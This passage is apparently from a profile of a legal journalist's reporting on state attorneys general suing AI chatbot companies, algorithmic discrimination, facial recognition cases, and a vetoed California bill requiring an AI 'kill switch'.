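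Tong's comparison rests on the idea that a company can be liable for how it designed a product, even if its customers chose to use it. That argument worked against tobacco companies, and the states' settlements over tobacco and opioids totalled many billions of dollars. But social networks and chatbots, unlike cigarettes, deliver words and pictures, so the companies behind them can invoke the First Amendment. Swift knew how strong that defence was, since his article calling government age restrictions "impossible in the US" appeared the next day.

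The comparison applies differently to chatbots. A social network mostly shows people what other users have written, but a chatbot writes its own replies, so it is harder for the developer to blame someone else for them. Besides addiction, the alleged harm can come from what a chatbot tells a vulnerable person, even if that person spends little time with it.

Events in 2026 supported Swift's suggestion that the states would confront AI companies. Kentucky sued Character Technologies over its chatbot service, Character.AI, and Bloomberg Law's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) called the suit the first state action against an AI chatbot. In June a coalition of state attorneys general was investigating OpenAI and had asked it for information on many topics. OpenAI told reporters it was cooperating, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition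 of State Attorneys General* (2026).

The states also have to protect their power to act. In the week of Swift's article, President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws, though Whitford pointed out that a president can't simply override them. Congress can override state laws, and 44 attorneys general opposed the KIDS Act, a federal bill on children's online safety, in 2026 because it would displace existing ones, including those on AI chatbots (Mondaq, 2026). Tong had said in December that attorneys general would defend the states' right to fill an "inexcusable federal vacuum".

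### Discrimination, facial recognition and loss of control

Swift talked about other AI risks on Reynolds's podcast, stressing discrimination most. A bank or landlord may turn someone down because a screening algorithm rated them a poor risk, and the person may never learn why. Companies always try to tell good customers from bad ones, he said, but AI could "enable illegal discrimination on a vast scale". He pointed to Facebook's settlement with the Justice Department over letting advertisers choose their audience by race. His remedy was transparency, so that people could see how these systems make decisions about them. He thought AI systems were even harder for consumers to understand than privacy policies.

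He was also wary of facial recognition, which he said makes a lot of mistakes. He described an unusual defence that Google and Meta used when Texas sued them over the technology. The companies argued that the state could not call their use of facial recognition illegal while using it itself, since Texas police agencies were customers of Clearview AI. Meta settled before a court could test the argument.

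None of Swift's known AI stories is mainly about cybersecurity or product liability, though both are on the service's list of subjects. None is mainly about loss of control, the possibility that an AI system will act against its operators' wishes and they will be unable to stop it, or about alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Alignment researchers also study sycophancy, but Swift wrote about it as a matter for state attorneys general. MLex does report on AI safety more broadly. Whitford (2026), in *Counsel for Anthropic, OpenAI flag privacy tradeoffs in AI safety*, quoted an Anthropic lawyer who said the tension between product safety and user privacy was among the hardest questions the company faced every day.

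Swift came closest to discussing loss of control over AI when he told Reynolds about a California bill on powerful AI systems, which Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed. He said the bill would have made developers build in a "kill switch" so that they could shut down an AI that behaves erratically or "goes rogue". The screen actors' union supported the bill, while prominent people in Silicon Valley said it would stifle innovation and make it harder for startups to raise money. Swift called these positions "two sides of the coin" and said MLex had wanted to capture both. He did not say whether he would have signed the bill, and no known story, post or interview gives his own view of loss of control or alignment.
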